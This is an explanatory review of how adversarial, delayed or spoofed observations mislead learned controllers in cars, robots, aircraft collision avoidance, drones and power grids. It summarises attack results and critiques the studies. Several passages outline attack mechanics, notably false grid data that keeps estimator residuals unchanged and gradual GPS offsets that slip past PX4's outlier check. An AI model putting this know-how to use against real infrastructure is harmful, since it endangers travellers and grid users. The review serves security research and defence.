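The PPO policy provides the clearest evidence that the harm depends on when an attack happens and which input it delays. Delaying one input at random moments didn't increase the policy's collisions, but the adversary's delays made it crash in more than a third of episodes. The adversary attacked less often, about 24 times per episode compared with almost 30 for the random delays, so the number of attacks can't explain the difference.

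For SAC, the split temporal adversary was only 1.4 points ahead of the calculated errors. The standard deviation between repetitions was about 3 to 4.5 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

The DARRL policy was almost twice as vulnerable to calculated errors as the other two policies, although DARRL is meant to protect against them. Xiong and Chang state that every policy was trained on clean observations, which makes it unclear how much of the DARRL defence they tested. Three of the percentages, 18.2, 32.2 and 18.6, don't fit the stated 250 episodes per condition, since each collision would add 0.4 percentage points. The discrepancies may be small, but the exact figures need checking.

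In another test, the adversary delayed the images reaching a policy that combines reinforcement learning with a vision-language model, a neural network that processes both pictures and text. The collision rate rose from 2 to 62 per cent, the largest effect in the study, while random delays and calculated errors had no effect. But the variances reported for the number of attacks are almost identical to those for the PPO policy, which suggests a copying error in the table, so the result needs to be repeated.

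Xiong and Chang's theoretical analysis suggests that a delay does the most harm when the input has changed a lot during the delay and the policy is highly sensitive to it. An old image can be harmless while a car waits at a red light, but the same delay matters when a pedestrian has just stepped into the road.

### Three cars at a junction

When several cars with learned policies share a road, an attack on one can also make the others fail. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) tested this with three cars at a T-junction in CARLA. Car 1 had to go straight, and cars 2 and 3 had to turn left. Each car's policy received a small camera image and five numbers, including the car's speed and its distance from the middle of the road.

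The attack altered the camera image but left the numbers correct. Its perturbation budget was 0.1, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, each could change by up to a tenth of the brightness range. It was a white-box attack, meaning it had access to the network's gradients, which show how a small change in each input would change the output. It used them to find image changes that raised the risk of collision.

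The table shows how often each car reached its destination in 50 episodes. The policy came from MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, and had no defence.

| Cameras under attack | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% | 78% |
| Car 1 | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Car 2 | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Car 3 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 40% | 0% | 0% |

These are success rates, and not every failed run was a collision. A run also failed if a car strayed too far from the middle of the road or pointed too far in the wrong direction. Even without an attack, car 2 failed in a third of its runs at the junction.

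An attack on car 3's camera reduced car 2's success rate from 66 to 10 per cent, even though car 2's own camera was working correctly. Car 3 may have driven into car 2's path. The study's design also lets cars share information from their camera images, so false information may have reached car 2 that way. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

With all three cameras under attack, the team's average reward fell by only a third, from 136 to 92, even though two of the three cars never reached their destinations. Cars trained with the study's own robust method had success rates of 78 to 90 per cent under the same attack. Wang and colleagues did not compare the attack with random noise of the same size, so their results don't show whether an ordinary noisy camera would cause similar failures.

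### A robot on an indoor track

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on a real ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot that uses a camera to drive around an indoor track. Each run started from the same place and lasted up to 300 steps. If the robot left the track, an operator recorded it and the run ended early.

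The robot learned its policy on the track itself. It earned more reward for driving faster, up to 0.36 m/s, and lost ten points for leaving the track. Training also aimed to limit speeds above 0.36 m/s to 5 per cent of steps. After training, the robot exceeded that speed in 4.2 per cent of steps when it was not under attack.

A separate neural network compresses each camera image into 128 numbers, which the policy receives along with the robot's measured speed and turn rate. The attack could change each of these 130 numbers by at most 0.1. The attacker could read and replace the numbers on their way to the policy, but couldn't see the policy's parameters or try out inputs on it in advance.

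To choose the errors, the attacker used recordings of safe driving and three models trained separately from the robot's policy:

1. The first model is a stand-in policy, which learns to do the same task.
2. The second learns to tell the situations in the safe recordings from those the stand-in gets into. It gives a high danger score to situations that the safe driver avoids.
3. The third learns from the recordings to predict the next observation after a given action.

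At each step, the attacker searches for the error δ that gives the highest value of:

danger(predict(o, stand-in(o + δ)))

The stand-in chooses an action from the false observation o + δ, where o is the correct observation. The third model predicts where that action leads from o, and the second model scores the danger. The attacker then sends o + δ to the robot's real policy. The attack works only if the real policy responds to the error δ in roughly the same way as the stand-in.

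It usually did. The table shows the results with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The two comparison attacks are designed to change the action as much as possible, without estimating which actions are dangerous.

| Condition | Access to the policy's parameters | Left the track |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0 of 20 |
| Random noise | No | 0 of 5 |
| First comparison attack, through the stand-in | No | 4 of 10 |
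| Second comparison attack, through the stand-in | No | 6 of 15 |
| Attack guided by recordings | No | 17 of 19 |
| First comparison attack, with the real policy | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Attack guided by recordings, with the real policy | Yes | 5 of 5 |

In the main attack, the median run lasted 93 steps, less than a third of the full length. Fan and colleagues also report an average safety cost of 65 per cent, compared with 9 per cent without an attack. This measure counts speeding, sharp turning and every step the robot didn't drive after leaving the track. A run that ends after 93 steps scores 69 per cent from the missing steps alone, so the 65 per cent average doesn't mean the robot was speeding for most of the run.

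Five runs are too few to show that random noise is harmless. If noise made the robot leave the track in 45 per cent of runs, all five runs would still be clean in about one experiment in 20. But the difference between 0 of 5 and 17 of 19 is very unlikely to be chance. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, a split that uneven would occur in about one experiment in 2,000.

The team ran the conditions in separate blocks over two days, so changes in the lighting or the robot's battery could have affected the results. However, the robot stayed on the track in the attack-free run that ended each session. With a budget of 0.2, an attack that used the policy's parameters made the robot leave the track in all nine runs, half of them within 35 steps. Random noise of the same size again caused no exits, this time in nine runs.

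Keeping the policy secret gave little protection against the main attack, which succeeded almost as often without access to its parameters. Secrecy helped more against the first comparison attack, whose exits fell from 5 of 5 to 4 of 10. In simulation, recordings of another safe policy for the same task worked about as well on average as recordings of the policy under attack, so publishing recordings of safe driving may also help someone attack a different controller.

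The same method had a smaller effect in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where each input could change by at most 0.007. In episodes of up to 1,001 steps, the average number of steps in which the car exceeded a 10 km/h limit rose from almost zero to about 12. The reward fell only slightly, from 257 to 247.

### Why chosen errors do more damage than random ones

An attacker can make many small errors push the policy in the same direction, whereas random errors mostly cancel out. Suppose that a policy has n inputs, and that changing any one of them by a small amount e changes the steering by g × e, to the left for some inputs and to the right for others. If each error can be at most ε, the two kinds of error have these effects:

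chosen errors = n × g × ε

typical random errors = √(n ÷ 3) × g × ε

The second line assumes that the errors are independent and that each is equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε. The chosen errors are then √(3n) times as powerful, which is a factor of about 20 for the robot's 130 inputs but only 3 for a cruise controller with three inputs. Real policies aren't this simple, but the calculation helps explain why random noise is a poor test for a policy that processes images.

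The attacker's advantage also builds up over time. A small push to the left at every step can take the robot off the track, whereas random pushes go both left and right, so the policy can correct them.

Random noise is sometimes harmful. Fan and colleagues also attacked four policies that Liu and colleagues had released, in simulated tasks with a small car and a drone. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps per episode, out of a maximum of 300, with a budget of 0.1. The attack had no access to the policy's parameters.

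| Task | No attack | Random noise | Attack guided by recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Circle | 0.7 | 39 | 97 |
| Car, Run | 0.1 | 34 | 59 |
| Drone, Circle | 0 | 12 | 43 |
| Drone, Run | 0 | 129 | 66 |

In the last task, random noise did about twice as much damage as the attack. Presumably the attacker's models did not identify the policy's weak points, while the noise was strong enough to cause trouble anyway. The two columns come from separate sets of 20 and 50 episodes, so small differences between them mean little, but random noise clearly made all four policies less safe.

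For accidental faults, the robot experiment shows only that this policy coped with small, independent errors in a handful of runs. Many real faults are not independent. A miscalibrated speed sensor is wrong in the same direction at every step, and dirt on a lens can shift many of the 128 image numbers together. A fault is unlikely to match the pattern an attacker would choose, but it can be as persistent as an attack and much larger. A constant error in a single sensor stopped Ziegler and colleagues' simulated robot from walking properly.

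A developer therefore can't estimate the effect of a fault by taking a value between the effects of random and chosen errors. It is more informative to test the policy with the forms that faults actually take, such as a constant bias, a frozen image or a missing reading.

### Could anyone carry out these attacks on a real car?

An attacker who can rewrite 130 numbers at every step has already broken into the machine and might as well send steering commands directly. Critics can also point out that nobody could make such precise changes from outside, because a sticker or laser changes what the sensor records but can't set each number in a compressed image independently.

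The experiments don't answer this objection directly, because none of them attacked a real sensor.

| Study | Where the policy drove | What the attack changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lohrasbi | Cruise-control task | The observation, so that danger looks like safety |
| Xiong and Chang | CARLA simulator | The age of the simulated image or the numbers |
| Wang and colleagues | CARLA simulator | Pixels in the simulated camera image |
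| Fan and colleagues, simulated tests | MetaDrive and four robot tasks | Numbers at the policy's input |
| Fan and colleagues, robot test | A real indoor track | Numbers computed from a real camera and motion sensors |

Only the robot test used real sensors, and its attack altered the sensor data after it had been processed. Fan and colleagues assume a compromised perception pipeline and did not try to deceive the camera. Zhang, Azad and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, make a similar assumption. They consider their attack plausible if the attacker has access to the vehicle's sensor values, but critics doubt that an attacker would have that access.

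According to Skysong Innovations, which licenses inventions from Arizona State University, existing research either manipulates the agent's observations to make it do something specific, or manipulates its physical surroundings without that control over the result. The more precise attacks have therefore tended to be less realistic.

An attacker with access to the observations doesn't always have access to the controls. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the policy ran on a workstation while a small computer on the robot handled the sensors, so the readings traveled between two machines. A compromised device on a car's CAN bus can also forge readings, although it might be able to forge some commands too.

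An attacker may also prefer false observations because safety checks might block a sudden, unexplained command. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) examines this for a neural-network cruise control that doesn't use reinforcement learning. It compares changes to the input with direct changes to the perception and control outputs, and tests whether an attack gets past safety interventions.

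Physical attacks on other automated systems also make the danger more credible. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Guo, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested an attack on commercial cruise-control products, which also rely on neural networks. They report that it can make a car accelerate unsafely and cause a rear-end collision. These tests and the lidar experiments by Sato and colleagues show that an attacker can create dangerous false observations from outside the vehicle. They don't show that an attacker could produce the finely calculated errors in the table, or how a policy trained by reinforcement learning would respond to a physical attack.

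Delays may be easier to cause than calculated errors, because the attacker only has to hold back a genuine reading. Xiong and Chang explain that driving software usually matches camera images with other data by their timestamps. If an attacker delays an image and changes its timestamp, the software can pair it with newer readings without detecting the mismatch. But their adversary also used the policy's intended actions to decide when to delay images, and random delays did much less harm in their experiment.

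The collision rates therefore measure a policy's sensitivity better than they estimate how often attackers will succeed on the road. They can also understate the danger, because an attacker can cover a camera lens without knowing anything about the policy, and this changes the image far more than any of these budgets allows.

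## How are aircraft and drones exposed?

Airliners receive false signals every day, while the attacks on learned driving policies took place in simulators and on an indoor track. But an airliner's collision avoidance system follows hand-written rules or a precomputed table, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Learned policies mainly control small drones, and there is less evidence about false observations in those systems.

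### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

A collision avoidance system is the last protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio. In the final minute before a possible collision, it gives the pilot a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

Regulators currently require a system called TCAS on larger passenger aircraft. ACAS X is a newer family of systems, with versions for airliners (Xa), large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu) and helicopters (Xr). According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

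Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how the two differ. TCAS extends both flight paths in a straight line and applies its rules to a single best estimate of the other aircraft's position. ACAS X looks up the cost of each possible advisory in a table. For the airliner version, the table comes from these steps:

1. Engineers describe an encounter by five values: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advisory already in force, and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation.
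2. They assign a large cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The smaller costs discourage needless alerts.
3. They estimate how likely each next situation is after each advisory. The other aircraft may accelerate at random, and the pilot may respond late.
4. A computer starts at the moment when the horizontal separation runs out, when each situation either is a collision or isn't. It then works backwards in time, one step after another.

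At each step back, the computer applies this equation:

cost(s, a) = immediate cost + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost available in s′

Here s is the current situation, a is an advisory, s′ is a possible next situation, and P is the probability of s′. This method is called dynamic programming.

The table gives costs for exactly known situations, which sensors can't provide. Transponders, the radios that answer other aircraft's queries, report altitude in rounded steps. The direction of a reply is hard to measure, and its errors persist from one reading to the next. ACAS X therefore works with a belief, a set of possible situations with a weight for each. It averages each advisory's cost over the belief b and picks the advisory with the lowest average:

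average cost(a) = Σₛ b(s) × cost(s, a)

Suppose the other aircraft is either slightly above or slightly below. The costs in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Advisory | Cost if it is above | Cost if it is below | Average if 50% likely above | Average if 80% likely above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Climb | 90 | 5 | 47.5 | 73 |
| Descend | 5 | 90 | 47.5 | 22 |

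When both positions are equally likely, waiting has the lowest expected penalty. When one of them is 80 per cent likely, descending does. In the real table, waiting is also the best choice when both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, because it isn't yet clear which one will end up higher. TCAS uses a cruder rule, which withholds the advisory when the other aircraft's track is too uncertain.

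The averaging method, called QMDP, treats the uncertainty as if it will disappear after the current step. When the uncertainty persists, this can make waiting look better than it is.

The belief also protects only against errors that the tracking software is designed to handle. In the example, a consistent false signal could lead the software to assign a 95 per cent probability to the other aircraft being above when it is below. The software would then calculate an average penalty of about 9 for descending, when the true penalty is 90.

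### How ACAS X differs from reinforcement learning

ACAS X and reinforcement learning start from the same kind of problem, a Markov decision process, and the cost equation above is a form of the Bellman equation. Reinforcement learning finds a solution by trial and error, whereas for ACAS X, engineers supply the probabilities and a computer calculates a cost for every entry in the table, including situations that almost never occur. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes the same division of work, in which the computer solves the decision process in advance and the software deals with uncertain measurements during the flight.

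ACAS X interpolates between table entries, so the costs change gradually. It therefore cannot give wrong answers in very narrow strips of inputs, as a neural network can. However, the table grows quickly with each additional variable.

Deep reinforcement learning avoids the table, and *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) studies one such system. Katz and colleagues call these techniques "often brittle" and say they need careful tuning to be safe. However, reinforcement learning is already used in testing. *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses it to search for the most likely ways a collision avoidance system could fail.

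The safety record of TCAS and the testing behind ACAS X are therefore not evidence that a learned policy would be safe in the same job. But they do show how much work it takes to get a collision-avoidance system accepted. The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months adjusting its logic, flew the airliner version through 279 scripted encounters, and then observed it in ordinary flights for nine months.

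### Forged transponder signals

TCAS finds an aircraft's distance by sending a query and timing the reply. Radio waves travel 300 m in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives one microsecond early makes the aircraft appear 150 m closer. A forger's equipment must therefore time its replies very precisely.

Researchers have built such equipment. On 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on two weaknesses that teams from Italy and Switzerland had reported. It lists TCAS II version 7.1 and all earlier versions as affected. The advisory's update history gives the year as 2024, but a separate notice from CISA (2025) confirms the 2025 date.

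| | Fake aircraft | Disabled advisories |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Sends radio signals with false location data | Impersonates a ground station and lowers a sensitivity setting |
| Effect | Fake aircraft on the display, possibly false advisories | No resolution advisories |
| Which equipment | TCAS II up to version 7.1 | The same, with transponders older than the DO-181F standard |
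| Remedy | None available | Replace TCAS with ACAS X, or upgrade the transponder |

Only the fake aircraft is a perception defect. The other attack leaves the observation alone and switches off the response to it.

CISA had received no reports of anyone using either weakness against real aircraft, and considered this unlikely outside a laboratory because the attacks need very specific conditions. It recommends ACAS X only as a remedy for disabled advisories. ACAS X can also track aircraft by their transponder replies, so a better decision table would not by itself reveal forged replies.

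ACAS X can also use ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast the position they have calculated from satellite navigation. Katz and colleagues explain that the software must check these positions by querying the other aircraft's transponder before using them for collision avoidance. The check also helps against spoofed satellite signals. These can make an aircraft broadcast a false position, but the timing of its transponder reply still depends on its true distance.

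### The false alerts near Washington

In the first week of March 2025, the collision avoidance system TCAS issued ten false resolution advisories to commercial and US Coast Guard aircraft near Washington's Reagan airport, warning crews of aircraft that were not there. Three aircraft broke off their landings. These figures come from a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefing cited in a letter by Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on two House committees (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

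The FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. According to the letter, the FAA had approved the system for a specific frequency range, with filters to prevent interference, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits.

At a Senate hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said the Navy had used the same frequency band as TCAS despite an FAA warning. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account. FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reported the agency's denial while an investigation was still open.

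According to the letter, the alerts came from TCAS, the older generation, so the incident is not evidence of a failure in ACAS X. The FAA attributes the alerts to interference from a counter-drone system, not to deliberately forged aircraft as in the attack described in the CISA advisory. The letter doesn't explain how the interference came to appear as aircraft.

Pilots must give an advisory priority over instructions from air traffic control, so a false advisory can override a controller's instruction. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, controllers stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others. The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which Katz and colleagues recall, shows why such a rule is needed. One crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory. But under the same rule, a pilot responding to a phantom aircraft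 can leave the planned path in crowded airspace.

Switching TCAS off would be a poor response because, in earlier modelling, it reduced the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one aircraft had it and about 62-fold when both had it and both crews responded.

### Satellite navigation interference since 2024

Interference with satellite navigation is much more common than false collision advisories. In March 2025, the UN agencies for aviation, telecommunications and shipping jointly expressed "grave concern" about a rise in jamming and spoofing (ICAO, *Protect satellite navigation from interference, UN agencies urge*, 2025).

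Estimates of the extent of GPS interference measure different things. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) attributes a count of recorded events to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, and an estimate of spoofed flights to a separate working group. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* reports figures from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The daily figure comes from a researcher Hunt interviewed for CNN in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026). Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* repeats the Finnish numbers from CNN.

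| Period | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to September 2024 | Interference events recorded by ICAO | 36,253 |
| One month | Spoofed flights, estimated by a working group | 41,000 |
| January to August 2024 | Increase in aviation spoofing, estimated by UNIDIR | 500% |
| 2025 | Reports of interference in Finland | 1,704 |
| January and February 2026 | Reports of interference in Finland | 421 |
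| Spring 2026 | Flights with GPS interference, worldwide | About 900 a day |
| Early 2026 | Jamming of ships in the Middle East crisis | Highest concentration on record |

The first two figures come from different methods, so they can't show a trend. ICAO's count works out at about 57 events a day, and the working group's estimate at about 1,400 flights a day. One event may affect many flights, and crews probably don't report every case. The Finnish numbers use the same kind of report throughout, and the monthly average rose by almost half, from 142 in 2025 to about 210 in early 2026.

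Gaur also mentions media reports of more jamming and spoofing in the Gulf of Aden and the Strait of Hormuz, which increased the risk of collisions at sea. The evidence for shipping doesn't include a count of incidents.

GPS interference is concentrated near conflicts. ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability* describes areas around Estonia, Finland and Kaliningrad where more than 10 per cent of passing aircraft detected interference within 24 hours. Ivo Müürsepp, a researcher at Tallinn University of Technology, attributes this to a network of many smaller jammers, meant mainly to protect Russian sites from drones.

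GAO, the US congressional audit office, reported in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that the FAA had no defined way to detect every kind of radio threat in real time. The FAA can therefore investigate incidents only after someone reports them, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*. Official counts could miss spoofing that no crew notices.

### Why spoofing is worse than jamming

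Jamming usually leaves the receiver without a position, so the crew knows to use another navigation system. In November 2026, about 50 aircraft over the Netherlands experienced GPS disruption for roughly 20 minutes, probably because of jamming. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol notified air traffic control and landed safely using other navigation systems. Dutch controllers judged that the incident posed no danger to safety.

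A spoofed receiver keeps supplying a position, so nothing prompts a controller that relies on it to switch to another source. If a hovering drone's false position drifts east at half a metre per second, the controller flies the drone west at the same speed to compensate. After a minute, the drone is 30 m west of where it should be, but the controller's input still shows it in the right place.

Jamming can produce a larger error than this. In the earlier dead-reckoning example, a small acceleration error put the position estimate off by 90 m after a minute without satellite signals. But software can detect that its estimate is getting worse, and can make the aircraft slow down, land or signal for help.

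False positions also affect other equipment. Hunt describes maps that shift by miles and problems with aircraft clocks and weather radar. The system that warns of high ground may issue a pull-up warning when the aircraft is at a safe altitude. One pilot said crews sometimes silence these warnings, which also removes the protection against flying into a real mountain. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, fears that crews will stop trusting the warnings.

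Interference has contributed to at least one fatal accident, the December 2024 crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft in Kazakhstan, which killed 38 people. According to Mondo, the pilots lost GPS and received warnings to pull up while trying to land in fog. Interference prevented them from landing at the planned airport, but it wasn't the primary cause of the crash.

An airline crew can check the aircraft's position against radar, ground transmitters and inertial sensors, and can ask air traffic control for it. A small drone flying on its own has fewer of these checks.

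### Learned policies on real drones

Learned policies have flown real drones. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* demonstrated one on a four-rotor drone, and the racing drone in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, published in Nature, beat human champions on a real course. The racing drone estimated its position and speed from an on-board camera and inertial sensors, without GPS. Spoofed satellite signals would not have affected it, but blurred images or inertial errors could have.

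Drones that travel to a distant target often use GPS. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) examines a common design in which the policy receives the distance and direction to the target, as well as a depth image showing how far away the surroundings are. The drone calculates the distance and direction from its own estimated position, so a false position changes both.

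A given error in position causes a larger error in direction as the drone approaches its target. If the target is 50 m to the north and the false position is 5 m too far east, the calculated direction is off by about 6 degrees. With the same position error, the direction is off by 27 degrees at 10 m from the target and by 45 degrees at 5 m.

A drone can hit an obstacle even when its depth image is correct, because a single network both steers towards the target and avoids obstacles. A false position changes the apparent direction of the target, which can change the network's action even with the same obstacle in view. An attacker can therefore search for a false position that makes the drone fly into the obstacle. Only the position has to change, so the attacker can try every value in a chosen range.

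PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, has a check that limits this attack. It estimates the drone's position with a version of the Kalman filter:

new estimate = prediction + K × (GPS reading − prediction)

The factor K determines how strongly the reading counts. If the difference in brackets is too large, PX4 ignores the reading, and a long series of ignored readings can reveal an attack. But PX4 has to accept smaller differences, because ordinary sensor errors also cause them. Suppose, to simplify, that K is 0.1 and the limit is 5 m. PX4 would reject a sudden jump of 10 m. But an attacker who keeps each reading 4 m to one side of the prediction moves the estimate by 0.4 m each time, and by 10 m after 25 readings.

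Jung and colleagues report that attacks were possible both against the policy alone and against the policy behind PX4's check. In the second case, the attacker did not know the autopilot's internal estimate. The search is still demanding because the attacker needs the policy's response to each candidate position. Jung and colleagues also assume that the attacker can work out the depth image from the drone's location, which would be difficult in a place the attacker hasn't mapped.

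### How learned drone policies respond to a false position

*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) tested a small but persistent error. At every step, the simulation added a random amount between 0.04 and 0.06 to the drone's position. Most of the learned policies overcorrected and flew well off course, while the paper's own method stayed close to the intended path.

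This error is almost a constant bias, with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of only about 0.006. Averaging many readings would therefore remove the random variation but leave the bias. The test shows that a drone can be led off course without large jumps in its position, but it doesn't measure how often that ends in a collision.

A false position can also make real obstacles appear in the wrong place. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) simulated spoofing that shifted the apparent positions of obstacles. Flight paths and distances from obstacles deviated more under ordinary learned policies than under a policy adapted to false observations. According to the paper, counting completed missions is not enough to judge the effect of such an attack, because a drone may reach its target after passing much too close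 to an obstacle.

The evidence on errors in image and inertial data is less specific to drones. Jung and colleagues cite earlier attacks on depth images but doubt they are practical, because an attacker would have to alter many pixels precisely. A black or frozen image requires no such precision. Drones stay level using the same kind of turn-rate sensor whose errors stopped Ziegler and colleagues' simulated robot from walking, but that test can't show how large an error a learned flight policy would tolerate. Random noise alone caused unsafe flying in Fan and colleagues' simulated drone tasks.

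Drones that fly beyond their operator's sight also have to detect other aircraft. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) says that US operators currently need a waiver or exemption for such flights and must show how they will avoid other traffic, which they can do with radar, other sensors or ADS-B. If a drone relies on GPS for its own position and on ADS-B for the positions of other aircraft, one spoofing transmitter could falsify both, and comparing the two would not reliably expose the error.

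## How are power grids, traffic signals and insulin dosing exposed?

Power grids, traffic signals and insulin dosing usually leave more time to notice a false reading than a drone in flight does. The three differ in how many other readings could expose the error and how much harm a wrong action can do. Most learned controllers for these jobs still run in simulation, as do most tests of how they respond to false readings.

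### What a learned grid controller observes

Engineers describe a power grid as a set of buses, the points where lines, power stations and consumers connect. Learned controllers mainly do two jobs on a grid. In voltage control, the policy keeps the voltage at every bus within limits by adjusting equipment such as generators and batteries. In topology control, it opens and closes switches to send power along different lines, which can relieve an overloaded line without paying power stations to change their output.

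In a power grid, the policy's observation comes from meters that may be hundreds of kilometres away. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam and Serpedin, 2026) describes two sources of these measurements. The SCADA system collects ordinary meter readings and switch positions, and phasor measurement units add precisely timed readings. Software at the control centre combines the measurements into a single estimate of the grid's condition. A learned controller may receive this estimate or the measurements themselves.

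A reinforcement learning prototype has been installed in at least one power grid control room. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020) describes voltage-control software at the control centre of the Jiangsu grid company in China. The software exchanged data with the company's energy management system every five minutes and chose an action in under 20 milliseconds. The reported tests used snapshots of the real grid, so they don't show how the grid would respond to months of automatic control.

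More recent projects still present learned controllers as assistants or research tools. A September 2026 conference talk listed by LF Energy (2026), an open-source software foundation, describes topology control as decision support for operators. The agents train on a benchmark network and observe voltages, line loads, power entering and leaving the grid, and switch positions. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) worked with grid operators on the benchmark in *MARL2Grid-TR*, which uses the French operator's simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) still calls practical deployment challenging, partly because a controller must perform well in rare emergencies.

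Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained topology controllers in simulation on a standard test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Their best controller kept the grid running for 98 per cent of a test lasting 8,064 steps, compared with about 10 per cent without any intervention. A version that received only line loads learned faster than one that received every available measurement, and performed about as well.

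Giving a controller fewer inputs makes training easier but removes information that could reveal a false line load. Zetto and colleagues' baseline controller looks for an action only when a line's load exceeds 98 per cent of its limit. If a false reading makes an overloaded line appear to be below that threshold, the controller does nothing. Zetto and colleagues did not test the controller with false readings.

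### How false data can satisfy the grid equations

Grid operators check for bad measurements by testing them against the known equations that power flows obey. Suppose three substations, A, B and C, are joined in a triangle by identical lines. In a common simplified model, the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its two ends, which is how far the alternating voltage at one end runs ahead of or behind the voltage at the other. The flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C must therefore equal the flow from A to C.

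Suppose line A–C has a limit of 80 MW and carries 90 MW. An attacker wants it to look safe.

| Readings | A–B | B–C | A–C | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40 MW | 50 MW | 90 MW | Yes, 40 + 50 = 90 |
| One reading altered | 40 MW | 50 MW | 60 MW | No, 40 + 50 is not 60 |
| Two readings altered | 40 MW | 20 MW | 60 MW | Yes, 40 + 20 = 60 |

The estimation software calculates the voltage angles that best fit all the readings. The differences between the readings and the flows it calculates are called residuals, and large ones trigger an alarm. Altering one reading leaves a residual of 10 MW on each line, which stands out if a meter is normally accurate to within 1 MW. But if the attacker alters two readings consistently, the residuals are zero and the overloaded line appears to be at 75 per cent of its limit.

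The same reasoning works for a grid of any size. Let z be the list of measurements, x the true voltage angles, and H a table of numbers that converts angles into the expected measurements. With ordinary meter errors e, the measurements are:

z = Hx + e

If x̂ is the software's estimate of the angles, the residual is z − Hx̂. Suppose the attacker picks any false shift c in the angles and adds Hc to the measurements. The estimate then moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

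(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the residual from before the attack, so the check gives the same result. Real grids follow more complicated equations, so the attacker also needs a reasonable estimate of the grid's current condition to make the false data fit.

Extra meters make the attack harder. If the operator in the example also measures the power entering or leaving each substation, the attacker has to change those three readings too, for a total of five out of six. If the attacker left any of those five unchanged, the readings would not match. Islam and Serpedin explain that altered measurements must stay consistent with the ones the attacker can't reach, and that many published attacks assume detailed knowledge of the grid.

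A successful attack could cause a topology controller to leave line A–C overloaded until protective equipment disconnects it. Line B–C would then have to carry all 140 MW that substation C draws. If that line also disconnects, C loses power.

### Tests of learned grid controllers

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) compared learned and conventional voltage controllers under false data, using a small 6-bus test grid and a standard 39-bus one. The attacker could test how each controller responded to different inputs but couldn't see its internal parameters. It could alter measurements by at most 5 per cent of the scaled observation. The paper doesn't report how many measurements the attacker changed.

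The conventional controller used model predictive control, which calculates actions from a simplified model of the grid. The learned controllers used the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and A2C. The table shows average rewards, which include penalties for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. Values closer to zero are better.

| Grid | Controller | No attack | Random changes | Chosen changes |
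|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses | Conventional | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses | PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 buses | A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 buses | Conventional | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 buses | PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses | A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

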